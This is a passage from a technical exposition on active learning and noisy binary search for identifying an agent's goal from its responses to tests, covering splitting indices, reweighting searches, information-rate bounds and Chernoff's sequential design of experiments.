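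| Star number | 7 | 7 | 1,023 |
| Lowest worst case | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The star number stays high because its definition lets one pick out the detectors and ignore the group tests. It describes the worst pool possible with the available situations. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* proves that in the worst pool, θ and 1/ρ both equal the smaller of the star number and 1/ε, apart from rounding. An evaluator who cannot influence the pool and knows nothing about it should therefore plan with the star number.

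The disagreement coefficient takes the actual pool into account, but it describes a procedure that treats all disagreements alike. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, use an example much like the last column to show how many extra tests such a procedure can require. If the agent wants only the exit, CAL runs an average of 93 detectors before it reaches the first group test, and about 190 tests in all, while always choosing the test that splits the remaining candidates most evenly takes ten.

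For a finite list with a known response table, the splitting index is the most informative of the three, because it reflects the available tests and assumes that the evaluator picks good ones. Computing it exactly is hard, since even eight goals have 28 pairs and about 268 million sets of pairs. But any one set gives an upper bound on ρ, and so a lower bound on the number of tests. A set of pairs that share one goal is often a good choice. If the evaluator already has the whole pool, simulating generalized binary search gives a more direct answer. The splitting index is more useful before the evaluator has collected the pool, because τ indicates how many situations to look through.

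The disagreement coefficient is often easier to calculate when the goals form a continuous family. For example, *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, 2026) derives it for agents whose responses follow a tree of yes/no rules. The number of tests grows only as a power of the logarithm of the pool's size if no path through the tree uses the same feature twice and the situations form a regular grid. The paper also shows that the number of tests can grow much faster without these assumptions.

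All of these counts include the tests needed to confirm the answer, such as the seven detectors that confirm g8. Hanneke reports an earlier result for procedures that only have to find a good answer, not confirm it. For these procedures, choosing tests eventually beats drawing them at random for every nontrivial goal in any family with finite VC dimension. An evaluator who has to justify a verdict can't rely on this result.

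### Average distances and a prior

The original splitting index covers every possible set of pairs, including sets made up of very unlikely goals. Tosh and Dasgupta (2017), in *Diameter-Based Active Learning*, replace it with an average that needs a prior π. For a surviving set V, let Φ(V) be the average distance between two goals drawn independently from the prior restricted to V. A test average-splits V by ρ if, whatever the response, it reduces the quantity

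π(V)²·Φ(V)

by at least a fraction ρ. This quantity adds up the distances between all surviving pairs, weighted by the prior probability of drawing each pair. The average splitting index is defined like the original one, with this reduction in place of the fraction of pairs removed. It is at least the original ρ divided by about 4·log(1/ε), for a tolerance of 2ε, so lists that are easy by the old measure are also fairly easy by the new one.

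Sampling makes the average practical for long lists. To choose a test, the evaluator does the following:

1. Draw a sample of surviving goals from the prior.
2. Use the pool to estimate the distance between each pair in the sample.
3. For each available test, add up the distances among the sampled goals that predict 1, and separately among those that predict 0, and note the larger sum.
4. Run the test for which this larger sum is smallest.

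This rule can select a different test from generalized binary search. Suppose a list has 101 equally likely goals. In one, the agent wants object 7. The other 100 are variants of wanting object 3. Any two variants differ in only 0.1% of situations, but each differs from the object 7 goal in 30%. Generalized binary search selects a test that divides the variants in half, which removes about 54% of the total distance. The distance rule selects a test that separates object 7 from all the variants, because that removes at least 86%. If the agent turns out to want object 3, an evaluator who accepts ε = 0.01 can stop after this single test, while generalized binary search can need up to seven.

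For the detectors with a uniform prior, the first test removes at least 26.5% of the total distance. This is more than the 1/7 of pairs removed in the hardest set, because most pairs don't include g8. As the prior probability of g8 approaches 1, the share of the distance removed falls toward 1/7.

The distance can also reflect what the evaluator wants to know. *Diameter-based Interactive Structure Discovery* (Tosh and Hsu, 2020) allows any symmetric measure of how much it matters to confuse two goals. If only object 7 is dangerous, the evaluator can set the distance to 1 when exactly one of the goals is g7 and to 0 otherwise. D7 then removes every pair that matters. The paper's method also handles occasional wrong responses by reducing the weight of a goal that predicted a different response, instead of eliminating it.

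Tosh, Tec and Tansey (2022) extend the method to candidates that predict response probabilities in *Targeted Active Learning for Probabilistic Models*. Their splitting index measures the expected reduction in distance instead of the worst case over responses. For consistent agents, they prove that reaching a small average distance with probability at least 5/6 takes at least 1/(2ρ) tests, unless the evaluator looks through at least 1/(2τ) situations. With 1,023 detectors, an exit and a uniform prior, ρ is about 0.0029 and the bound is about 170 tests. The true number is about 850, or about five times the bound.

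The lower bound becomes much weaker when responses are random. It drops to 1/(2√ρ), or about nine tests in the same example, and applies only if the randomness is tiny. An agent that sometimes gives the opposite response could do so only about twice in a million responses. The corresponding upper bound can grow with 1/ρ², so for noisy agents this theory leaves a very wide range for the number of tests needed.

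Tosh and colleagues also replayed a screen of 100 cancer drugs on 20 types of cancer cell, looking for drugs that kill some types and spare most others. After 10% of the experiments, their method ranked such a drug above another drug 71% of the time, compared with 67% for a method that maximizes information and 60% for random choice. Only nine drugs met this description in the model fitted to the full data, so the difference between 71% and 67% is weak evidence that their method is better than maximizing information.

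### Agents that match no candidate exactly

Price and Zhou drop the assumption that some candidate predicts every response. The best candidate may be wrong in up to a fraction η of situations, and an adversary may choose which ones. They prove that if some procedure can reach an error on the order of η with m tests, their procedure can do so using on the order of m·log N tests. This guarantee requires the tolerance ε to be at least a constant multiple of η.

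The argument is simplest for a consistent agent. For each test, let r be the total weight of the goals that predict the less likely response. If the agent always gives the likelier response, m tests eliminate a total weight of at most m times the largest r. So if m tests can identify the goal, some test must have an r on the order of 1/m or more. Generalized binary search always runs the test with the largest r, which eliminates at least that share of the weight, so on the order of m·log N tests are enough.

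To tolerate errors, Price and Zhou make three changes:

- A wrong prediction multiplies a goal's weight by about 0.82 instead of eliminating the goal.
- The procedure picks at random among many tests with a large r, so an adversary can't place all the errors on one predictable test.
- If most of the weight gathers on a cluster of similar goals, the procedure halves the cluster's weight when it chooses tests. Without this step, it might keep comparing goals within the wrong cluster and hardly ever test the cluster against the rest.

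Price and Zhou also prove that finding a strategy within a factor c·log N of the best possible is NP-hard for some constant c > 0, using a set cover argument like the one for the average number of tests. A fast general method therefore probably can't do much better. Their guarantee has unspecified constants, so an evaluator can't use it to calculate how many tests to run. It also assumes that the evaluator knows how common each situation is and can run any of them. They leave open how well the result carries over to a finite sample of situations.

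A more recent result covers agents that often depart from the best candidate. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proves that, for every family of goals, choosing tests rather than drawing them at random reduces the leading term in the number needed. Earlier general bounds multiplied this term by the disagreement coefficient or a similar measure, which could cancel the whole advantage. If the best candidate is wrong in 10% of situations and the evaluator wants an error rate within one percentage point of that, random testing takes on the order of 1,000·d tests, while the leading term for chosen tests is on the order of 100·d.

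The difficulty with detectors remains, because a lower bound in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* contains a separate term equal to the smaller of the star number and 1/ε. If the best candidate is wrong in only 0.1% of situations and ε is also 0.1%, the term that depends on errors is about d, but the separate term can be 1,000. Rare informative tests therefore matter most for agents that closely follow one of the candidate goals.

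These bounds allow for arbitrary errors, but an evaluator who knows how the randomness works can use that knowledge. Response probabilities may follow a logistic curve, as they do for a Boltzmann agent with two actions. For this case, *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) gives a procedure whose number of tests is at most a polynomial in the lowest possible number, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the number of features. In one example, the agent's behavior switches somewhere along a row of N positions, and the procedure needs only a power of log N tests to predict its response probabilities accurately.

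## When answers vary independently from trial to trial

An agent with independent noise gives the opposite of the predicted response with some probability p below one half, independently on each trial. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) notes that this model may suit errors that resemble measurement error.

Suppose a coin lies on the far side of a bridge, and the evaluator can set the bridge's risk of collapse to 5%, 15%, and so on up to 85%. The eight candidate goals differ in the highest risk the agent will accept for the coin, which is 10%, 20%, and so on up to 80%. If the agent is consistent, binary search finds its limit in three tests. Now suppose p is 10% and the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of naming the wrong limit.

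Plain elimination cannot meet this target. Suppose the true limit is 50% and the first test sets the risk to 45%. One time in ten, the agent wrongly refuses to cross. When it does, the evaluator eliminates the limits from 50% to 80%, including the true one. If the agent then correctly crosses at 25% and 35%, the evaluator names 40%. The evaluator cannot detect the mistake from the three responses, because they are all consistent with a limit of 40%. As with the group tests in the maze, all three responses are right only 73% of the time. With a million goals and 20 tests, all 20 responses are right only 12% of the time.

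### Repeating each test

Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, proved that any procedure for consistent agents can be made to tolerate random errors if the error rate stays below a bound under one half. The method is to repeat each test until the agent's usual response is clear. Nowak analyzes a version with a fixed number of repeats, R:

1. Choose a test by generalized binary search.
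2. Run it R times.
3. Treat the majority response as the agent's true response, and eliminate every goal that predicts the other one.

If a consistent agent would need n₀ tests, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most n₀·exp(−R(½ − p)²). To keep this below δ, the evaluator needs

R ≥ ln(n₀/δ) / (½ − p)².

For the bridge, the bound is ln(60)/0.16, or 25.6, which means 26 repeats and 78 tests. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (2016) gives a bound half as large, which means 13 repeats and 39 tests.

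An exact calculation gives a much smaller number, with 5 repeats and 15 tests being enough. The majority of five responses is wrong only if the agent makes at least three errors, which has probability 0.86%. The chance that at least one of three majorities is wrong is therefore 2.5%. Three repeats are too few because they give an 8.2% chance of a wrong verdict.

The evaluator can save more tests by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* describes Kääriäinen's method as using a sequential test to determine when to stop repeating. Suppose the evaluator repeats each test until one response has occurred two more times than the other. The wrong response reaches that lead first with probability 1/(1 + 9²), or 1.2%, and each test is run 2.44 times on average. The evaluator then runs an average of 7.3 tests over the whole search and picks the wrong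 limit at most 3.6% of the time, whichever limit is true.

These figures don't depend on the goals having an order. They apply to the three group tests in the maze and to any other search that takes three tests with a consistent agent. Repetition is less efficient on longer lists, because a longer search has more majorities that could be wrong, so each one has to be more reliable. If a consistent agent needs about log N tests, repetition brings the total to the order of log N × log log N.

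### Reweighting goals instead of eliminating them

Nowak's soft-decision search avoids this extra factor by never eliminating a goal. The evaluator gives every goal a weight, starting with equal weights that add up to 1, and chooses an assumed error rate q between p and one half. Each step has three parts:

1. Run the test for which the weights of the goals predicting each response are closest to equal.
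2. Multiply the weight of every goal that predicted the observed response by 1 − q, and every other weight by q.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

At the end, the evaluator names the goal with the largest weight. If q equals the true error rate, this is Bayes' rule.

If q = 25% and the agent with a limit of 50% wrongly refuses at a risk of 45%, the limits from 10% to 40% each have weight 0.1875 and those from 50% to 80% each have 0.0625. The most even split is then at 35%, where the agent correctly crosses. This gives the 40% limit weight 0.3 and the other seven 0.1 each. The most even split is now at 45%, so the rule repeats the test that the agent wrongly refused. If the agent crosses this time, the five limits from 40% to 80% each have weight 1/6, and the true limit is tied for the highest weight.

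Nowak proves an error bound for a slightly modified version of this search. After n tests, the chance that the leading goal is wrong is at most

N(1 − λ)ⁿ ≤ N·exp(−λn),

with λ = min{(1 − c*)/2, 1/4} × (1 − q(1 − p)/(1 − q) − p(1 − q)/q).

c* is the coherence parameter. It is 0 for the bridge, as it was for the list of extra steps an agent would walk. With p = 10%, the best q is 25%, which gives λ = 0.1. The simpler exponential form of the bound requires 51 tests, and the other form requires 49.

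The proof tracks the odds against the true goal, which start at 7 to 1. Each test multiplies these odds by at most 1 − λ on average. The evaluator can name a wrong goal only if the odds against the true one are at least 1 to 1, and the probability of that is at most the average odds.

The modification addresses a problem that Nowak describes in *Noisy Generalized Binary Search*: once one goal has most of the weight, almost every response is predictable and the search can slow down. Suppose the 40% limit has 80% of the weight. Most of the weight is then on crossing at a risk of 35% and on refusing at 45%. The modified rule picks one of these neighboring tests at random. Every other limit predicts the same response to both tests, so it disagrees with the 40% limit on one of them. If the 40% limit is wrong, the evaluator therefore has an even chance of running a test that separates it from the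 true limit.

This argument requires a 1-neighborly list, with a chain of tests in which each step changes only one goal's prediction. If several goals changed predictions at the same step, the true goal could agree with the wrong favorite on both tests and gain almost nothing. The ten maze tests don't form such a chain, so the bound doesn't cover them. An evaluator can still reweight the eight goals in the same way.

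### How much information a noisy response carries

A consistent agent's response to an evenly split test gives one bit of information. If p is 10%, the response only moves the odds between the two halves of the list from even to 9 to 1. The uncertainty that remains is

H(p) = p·log₂(1/p) + (1 − p)·log₂(1/(1 − p)),

or 0.47 bits, so the response has supplied 1 − H(p) = 0.53 bits. This information rate falls quickly as the agent becomes less reliable.

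| Error rate p | Information per response, in bits | Responses per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 |

The rate gives a lower bound on the average number of tests, whichever tests are available. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, a procedure that is right with probability 1 − δ on N equally likely goals averages at least

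(log₂ N − H(δ) − δ·log₂(N − 1)) / (1 − H(p))

tests. For the bridge this is 4.8 tests. Repeating until one response leads by two averages 7.3, so no cleverer procedure could save more than 2.5 tests on average.

Procedures that come close to this rate on long ordered lists are more than fifty years old. In 1963 Michael Horstein designed a way to send a message over a noisy channel when the sender can see what arrives. The receiver keeps a probability for every possible message and repeatedly asks which side of the median the true one lies on. Marat Burnashev and Kamil Zigangirov changed the rule in 1974. As *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) describes it, their procedure picks at random between the two ends of the small interval that contains the median. On average it needs at most

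(log₂ N + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − p)/p)) / (1 − H(p))

tests when all positions are equally likely. Computer scientists overlooked this result for decades, probably because the paper was available only in Russian, according to Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2025), in *Noisy (Binary) Searching*. They prove a similar bound with the last term in the numerator replaced by 3:

(log₂ N + log₂(1/δ) + 3) / (1 − H(p)).

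For the bridge, the older bound is 19.8 tests and the newer one is 19.4. The newer bound is lower whenever p is below 1/9. When p is 0.1%, for example, the newer bound is 10.4 tests and the older one is 17.5. For noisier agents the older bound is lower. When p is 30%, the older bound is 72 tests and the newer one is 87.

Dereniowski and colleagues also choose at random between two neighboring tests, but with probabilities that split the weight evenly on average. Suppose the 40% limit has 60% of the weight, lower limits have 25% and higher ones 15%. No single test divides the weight evenly. The candidates that would refuse have 25% of the weight if the risk is set to 35%, and 85% if it is set to 45%. If the evaluator picks 35% with probability 7/12 and 45% with probability 5/12, the weight on refusal averages 50%.

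After each response, the evaluator multiplies the weight of every goal that predicted it by 2(1 − p), or 1.8, and every other weight by 2p, or 0.2, and does not rescale the results. The logarithm of the true goal's weight rises by an average of 0.53 bits per test, while the combined weight of the wrong goals does not rise on average. The evaluator stops when one goal has at least 95% of the total weight. This takes about log₂ N + log₂(1/δ) bits, plus at most 3 bits for overshoot.

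Dividing these bits by the average gain requires justification because the number of tests is random and depends on the responses. A 2008 proof by Michael Ben-Or and Avinatan Hassidim did not justify this step. Dereniowski and colleagues justify it with Wald's identity, a theorem about sums that stop at a random time.

Their 5% error rate is an average over equally likely limits. To guarantee that rate whichever limit is true, the evaluator can first shift the list by a random amount, which adds a number of tests proportional to log(1/δ)/(1 − H(p)). For an uneven prior, *Noisy searching* (2021), an earlier version of the same paper, replaces log₂ N with the entropy of the prior plus smaller terms.

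### Comparing the methods on short and long lists

The figures in the table are for p = 10%, δ = 5%, and a binary search that would need log₂ N tests with a consistent agent. The repetition figures use the same number of repeats, or the same required lead, for every test in the search.

| Number of tests | 8 goals | 1,024 goals | 2²⁰ goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the average | 4.8 | 17 | 35 |
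| Repetition until one response leads, average | 7.3 | 37 | 75 |
| Majority vote with fixed repeats | 15 | 70 | 180 |
| Dereniowski and colleagues, bound on the average | 19 | 33 | 51 |
| Nowak, bound for reweighting | 51 | 100 | 169 |
| Nowak, bound for repetition | 78 | 340 | 760 |

On the list of eight, the upper bounds are far above what the evaluator needs. Nowak's repetition bound uses only the distance between p and one half, so it doesn't account for how rarely a 10% error rate produces three errors in five trials. Even the sharper 2016 version allows a 20% chance of a wrong majority after five repeats, when the true chance is 0.86%. The reweighting bound starts at N and stays above 1 for the first 19 tests, so it gives no information about them. Of the 19.4 tests in the bound of Dereniowski and colleagues, only 5.6 come from the length of the list, while 8.1 come from the error tolerance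 and 5.6 from the constant 3. These last two parts stay the same as the list grows, so they make up a much smaller share of the bound for a million goals.

Reweighting is therefore most useful on long lists. For lists of 8, 16, 32 and so on, Dereniowski and colleagues' upper bound on the number of tests reweighting needs first falls below the number for majority voting at 32 goals. At 256 goals, it also falls below the number for repeating each test until one response leads. Reweighting may need fewer tests than these methods on shorter lists too, because its figure is an upper bound while theirs are exact.

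In *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, Gretta and Price (2024) tested a much noisier case, with a 40% error rate per test and a 15% chance of identifying the wrong candidate. Their reweighting procedure beat repetition on lists of more than about 1,000 candidates, so an evaluator with a short list loses little by repeating tests. With a billion candidates, repetition needed 2.3 times as many tests. Two older procedures by Richard Karp and Robert Kleinberg also avoid the extra log log N factor, but they did worse than repetition in these experiments because their constants are so large.

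Average test counts need careful interpretation when δ is not tiny. Gretta and Price point out that an evaluator can reduce the average to nearly 1 − δ times its original value by sometimes naming a goal at random without running any tests. When δ is 5%, this saves almost 5% of the tests on average and uses up nearly all of the permitted errors. It doesn't help an evaluator who has to justify the verdict on a particular agent.

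### Searching for a goal and then confirming it

A very small error tolerance does not necessarily require as many tests as these bounds suggest. In *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning*, Naghshvar, Javidi and Chaudhuri (2013) divide testing into a search phase, which finds the likely goal, and a confirmation phase. During the search, each response gives at most 1 − H(p) bits. During confirmation, the evaluator can run a test that separates the suspected goal from all the others. If the suspicion is correct and p = 10%, the expected response multiplies the odds in its favor by 9, and an error divides them by 9. The log-odds rise by an average of 0.8 × log₂ 9, or 2.54 bits, per test, a quantity known as the KL divergence.

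Suppose there are 2²⁰ goals and the evaluator accepts a one-in-2²⁰ chance of naming the wrong goal, or about one in a million. Meeting that tolerance adds 38 tests at the search rate but only about 8 at the confirmation rate. The lower figure requires that the evaluator can build, for every goal, a test that singles it out. No single test on the bridge does this, because separating a 40% limit from 30% takes a different risk than separating it from 50%. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) shows that confirmation then takes twice as many tests, or about 16. No method can do better, apart from lower-order terms.

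Naghshvar and colleagues score each test by how much evidence it gives for each goal against a mixture of all its rivals, averaged over the goals' current weights, and choose the test with the highest score. In simulations with an error rate of 20% and as few as five goals, this method took fewer tests than Nowak's modified search. They warn against drawing the same conclusion from the published upper bounds, because one method's bound may be higher due to a loose proof rather than a slower procedure.

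### Error rates that vary by test

On the bridge, an agent that accepts a risk of up to 50% may cross almost every time when the risk is 5% and refuse almost every time when it is 85%, but at 49% the agent is nearly indifferent. Chakraborty, Das and Magdon-Ismail (2012) note in *Near-Optimal Target Learning With Stochastic Binary Signals* that error rates often approach one half near the threshold in practice, while most of the theory assumes a fixed rate below one half. Repeating a test at 49% until the majority answer is reliable could take thousands of runs.

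Gretta and Price avoid this by changing what the evaluator looks for. They assume only that the probability of a given response rises steadily along the list of tests. For the bridge, this means that the agent refuses more often as the risk increases. The evaluator chooses a target probability τ and a tolerance ε, and has to find a place on the list where the probability is within ε of τ. Finding the dose of a poison that kills half of a population is the same kind of problem. With n positions on the list, the procedure needs at most

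(1/C) × (log₂ n + O(log^(2/3) n · log^(1/3)(1/δ) + log(1/δ)))

tests, where C is the information capacity of a channel whose two inputs produce the response with probabilities τ − ε and τ + ε. For τ = ½, C equals 1 − H(½ − ε), the information rate at an error rate of ½ − ε. Gretta and Price also prove that no procedure can improve on the leading term, log₂ n / C.

Suppose the evaluator has 1,024 closely spaced risk levels and a tolerance of five percentage points. The leading term alone gives about 1,380 tests to find the level where the agent refuses half the time, and about 480 to find the level where it refuses 90% of the time. The second search takes fewer tests because responses vary less at that level, which makes a five-point difference easier to detect.

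Gretta and Price's procedure starts with an ordinary reweighting search. If the search reaches a stretch of positions with nearly indifferent responses, it may keep moving among them without settling on one. These are the positions the evaluator is looking for, and Gretta and Price prove that, with high probability, a fixed share of the visited positions is good enough. The evaluator therefore picks evenly spaced entries from the sorted record of visits, searches that short list and checks the result with repeated tests. In their experiments, the second search took 28% of the tests, although in theory its share becomes negligible on very long lists.

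### When the evaluator underestimates the error rate

The evaluator uses an assumed error rate to decide when to stop, and will stop too early if that rate is too low. The plan of repeating until one response leads by two was designed for p = 10%. The table shows how often each repetition plan for the bridge gives the wrong limit at higher error rates.

| True error rate | Five repeats, majority vote | Repeat until one response leads by two |
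|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 16% | 17% |
| 30% | 41% | 40% |

Reweighting has the same weakness. Nowak's bound requires q to be greater than p, because otherwise the weights change too much after each response. With q = 10% and p = 30%, a test that separates the true goal from all the others multiplies the odds against it by 9 after an error and by 1/9 after a correct response. On average it multiplies them by 2.8, so the proof fails. The true goal's weight still tends to grow relative to the others over many tests, since most responses are correct, but a goal with 95% of the weight no longer has a 95% chance of being the true one.

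Overestimating the error rate is much safer. An evaluator who plans for 20% must wait until one response leads by three. If the true rate is 10%, the search averages 11.2 tests, compared with 7.3 if the evaluator had planned for 10%, and is wrong 0.4% of the time. If the true rate is 20%, it averages 14.5 tests and still meets the 5% target. *Probabilistic Bisection Converges Almost as Quickly as Stochastic Approximation* (2016) uses a similar margin when the error rate is unknown and varies by test. The method replaces the raw response with a signal whose reliability has a known minimum, then updates the weights as if the reliability were below that minimum.

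The evaluator can also estimate the error rate during testing. With five repeats of each of three tests, an average of 1.5 of the 15 responses disagree with the majority for their test if p is 10%, and 3.8 if it is 30%. A single search is too short to measure p accurately, and *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017) shows that errors in such estimates carry over into the weights. *Thompson Sampling Guided Stochastic Searching on the Line for Deceptive Environments* (2017) treats the noise as another unknown in the Bayesian model. On the bridge, the evaluator could list each limit three times, with error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, update the weights of all 24 combinations, and add up the weights for each limit before naming one.

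## Allocating tests between goals that predict nearly the same behavior

The bridge test separates two goals cleanly because one predicts that the agent crosses and the other predicts that it refuses. Each test provides much less evidence when both goals predict nearly the same mix of responses. If the agent would enter a room 55% of the time with one goal and 50% with the other, telling them apart can take hundreds of tests, even if the list has only those two goals.

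### Evidence per test

To compare two goals, the evaluator divides the probability that one gives to the observed response by the probability that the other gives to it, and adds up the logarithms of these ratios over all tests. If the agent enters with probability p under the true goal g and with probability q under the rival h, each test adds an average of

D(g‖h) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

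This is the general formula for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Natural logarithms give it in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, says the divergence is important because it measures how fast the rival's probability approaches zero. An evaluator who starts from even odds needs about ln(1/δ) nats in total, so the number of tests is roughly ln(1/δ)/D(g‖h). We call this the leading count because it dominates when δ is very small.

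| Entry rate under the true goal | Entry rate under the rival | Nats per test | Leading count, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.76 | 2.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 12.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 229 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 920 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 23,000 |

The number of tests needed to tell two goals apart depends on which one the agent has. Suppose one goal predicts that the agent enters 50% of the time and the other predicts 90%. An agent with the first goal will soon walk past, which is unlikely under the second. If the agent has the second goal, ruling out the first takes more tests, because a run of entries is not so surprising at a 50% entry rate.

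An evaluator who can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough also needs fewer tests on average. With rates of 0.55 and 0.50, keeping both kinds of error at 1% takes an average of about 900 tests this way, compared with about 2,150 when the number is fixed in advance.

### Small differences in value

For a Boltzmann agent, let the gain from entering instead of walking past be v under the true goal and v′ under the rival. A general formula that Deshmukh, Bhashyam and Veeravalli (2019), in *Sequential Controlled Sensing for Composite Multihypothesis Testing*, give for a wide class of distributions becomes

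D = A(βv′) − A(βv) − p·β(v′ − v), with A(x) = ln(1 + eˣ).

The slope of A at βv is p, so the first-order terms cancel. For small differences, this leaves

D ≈ ½·β²·p(1 − p)·(v − v′)².

The number of tests therefore grows with the inverse square of the difference in value. Suppose β = 1, δ = 0.01 and the rival goal makes the agent indifferent. The leading count is 42 tests if entering is worth 1 unit more under the true goal, 235 if it is worth 0.4 units more, 926 for 0.2 units and about 3,700 for 0.1 units.

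The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the agent is indifferent. If the gain is 3 units under the true goal and 2.8 under the rival, the agent nearly always enters under both, and the number of tests needed rises from 926 to about 4,800. The contrast is greater when the agent chooses more consistently. With β = 3, the same 0.2-unit difference takes 107 tests near indifference but about 168,000 at gains of 3 and 2.8. An evaluator trying to distinguish two similar goals should therefore look for situations where the agent is nearly indifferent.

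### Chernoff's procedure

The best test can depend on which goal is true. Suppose the agent enters in test X 90% of the time under g and 50% under h, and in test Y 50% of the time under g and 90% under h. If g is true, distinguishing it from h takes about 9 runs of Y or 12.5 runs of X. If h is true, X is the better choice. The evaluator doesn't know which goal is true, and a longer list adds more candidates to rule out, each of which may require a different test.

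Herman Chernoff's solution, published in 1959, is to act as if the goal with the most support so far were the true one. For a list of any length, the procedure is as follows:

1. Find the leader, the goal under which the responses so far are most probable.
2. Choose the mix of tests that gives the most evidence per test against the leader's hardest rival.
3. Draw one test from this mix at random, run it and update the evidence.
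4. Repeat until the evidence for the leader against every rival reaches a set threshold, then name the leader.

If q(T) is the share of test T in the mix and D_T is the KL divergence for that test, the mix in step 2 achieves the rate

D*(g) = max over q of min over h ≠ g of Σ q(T)·D_T(g‖h).

This is a max-min problem, and linear programming solves it. The evaluator can do so for every goal before testing the agent.

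Once the true goal g permanently becomes the best-supported candidate, the evidence against every rival grows by at least D*(g) per test on average. The evidence against the rival that is slowest to rule out therefore reaches ln(1/δ) after about ln(1/δ)/D*(g) tests.

No procedure can do much better. Let n(T) be the average number of times that some procedure runs test T when g is true. Its average evidence against rival h is then Σ n(T)·D_T(g‖h), an identity with which Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, starts a common proof of many such limits. Dividing each n(T) by the total number of tests gives a mix, so against at least one rival the evidence is at most D*(g) times that total. But the procedure has to name g with probability at least 1 − δ if g is true, and at most δ if the rival is true. The verdict alone then carries at least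 (1 − 2δ)·ln((1 − δ)/δ) nats of evidence, and the full record of responses can't carry less. The average number of tests is therefore at least

(1 − 2δ)·ln((1 − δ)/δ) / D*(g).

Deshmukh and colleagues point out that this lower bound holds at any tolerance δ, while most earlier ones held only as δ approached zero. At δ = 0.01, the bound is about 2% below the leading count.

Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli (2012), in *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing*, give an example that shows how much the evaluator gains by adapting. It has the same structure as three detectors and an agent that wants one of three objects. With 10% errors and a fixed number of tests, a schedule set in advance makes the chance of a wrong verdict shrink at a rate of 0.34 nats per test. Choosing each detector in light of the responses raises this to at least 0.45. If the evaluator can also stop early, the max-min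 formula gives 1.76 nats. (The paper prints 0.51 for this last case, which is its upper limit for a fixed number of tests.)

### The maze with 10% errors

Suppose the agent gives the wrong response 10% of the time in the maze with the ten original tests. A test then yields an average of 1.76 nats of evidence against a rival goal that predicts the opposite response, and none against one that predicts the same response.

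If the agent wants object 1, detector D1 separates g1 from all seven rivals, so the best mix is D1 alone, with a leading count of 2.6 tests at δ = 0.01. Each of the other six objects has its own detector and the same leading count.

If the agent wants only the exit, the rivals hardest to separate from g8 are g1, g2 and g4, and each of the ten tests can separate g8 from at most one of them. The evaluator's best strategy is therefore to run the three group tests equally often. This gives 1.76/3 = 0.586 nats per test against each of these rivals, and a leading count of 7.9. With detectors alone, the rate would fall to 0.251 nats per test and the count would rise to 18.

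When so few tests are needed, it matters that they come in whole numbers. Each response in D1 moves the evidence by ln 9, or 2.2 nats. If the evaluator considers only g1 and g2, stopping at a lead of two "enters" responses leaves a 1.2% chance of error, slightly above the target, so the evaluator has to wait for a lead of three. This takes 3.7 tests on average and has an error rate of 0.14%. The floor for that error rate is also 3.7 tests, so the extra tests made the result more accurate than the evaluator required. Balsubramani found a similar pattern with Chernoff's rule on questions from a national science assessment. The number of questions the rule used was much closer to the floor for its actual error rate than to the classical limit.

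### Finding the leader

The leading counts for the eight goals average 3.3 tests, but the information rate 1 − H(p) implies that any procedure must average at least 5.4 at this tolerance. The leading count can fall below the true minimum because it leaves out the tests needed to find the leader. The larger maze has 1,023 objects and an exit, with ten group tests and a detector for each object. The leading count for any object there is still 2.6, but the information rate implies an average of at least 18 tests.

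*On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2025) proves that, for a version of Chernoff's procedure, the average number of tests run while the wrong goal leads is finite and does not depend on δ.

A fixed amount can still be large. A search in the larger maze starts with all 1,024 goals tied. If the evaluator breaks ties by choosing the lowest-numbered goal, the leader is g1 and its best mix is D1. When the agent walks past, the leader becomes g2 and the next test is D2. The evaluator tries the detectors one by one, running about 640 tests on average before first trying the right one. Repeating each of the ten group tests until one response leads by three would take 37 tests on average, with at most a 1.4% chance of error.

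Chernoff recognized this weakness. The 1973 survey calls the approach "very coarse" for moderate numbers of tests and notes that it relies on the leading candidate as heavily after a few responses as after many. It also reports simulations in which a rival method by Box and Hill needed fewer tests at error rates of about 5%. Their method picks tests by an approximate measure of expected information, but it is generally not the best as δ approaches zero. *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria* (Meeter, Pirie and Blot, 1968) found that minor changes to Chernoff's procedure improved its results.

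One such change is to search first and confirm later. Mohammad Naghshvar and Tara Javidi proposed a policy that explores until some goal's probability passes a threshold above one half, and only then uses Chernoff's mix. In *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (2012), they also prove a lower bound that covers both phases. Apart from some constants that it subtracts, the bound is

(uncertainty removed in the search)/I_max + (log-odds added in confirmation)/D_max,

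where I_max is the most information any test can give about the whole list, and D_max is the largest KL divergence any test offers between two goals. For the larger maze with δ at one in a billion, the search term is about 16 tests if the search ends when one goal reaches 90%. Confirmation adds about 10.5, for a total of 26.6 before the constants. The information rate alone gives about 19 tests, and the KL divergence alone gives 12. Naghshvar and colleagues prove an upper bound with the same two parts for their later method, which needs no switch between phases.

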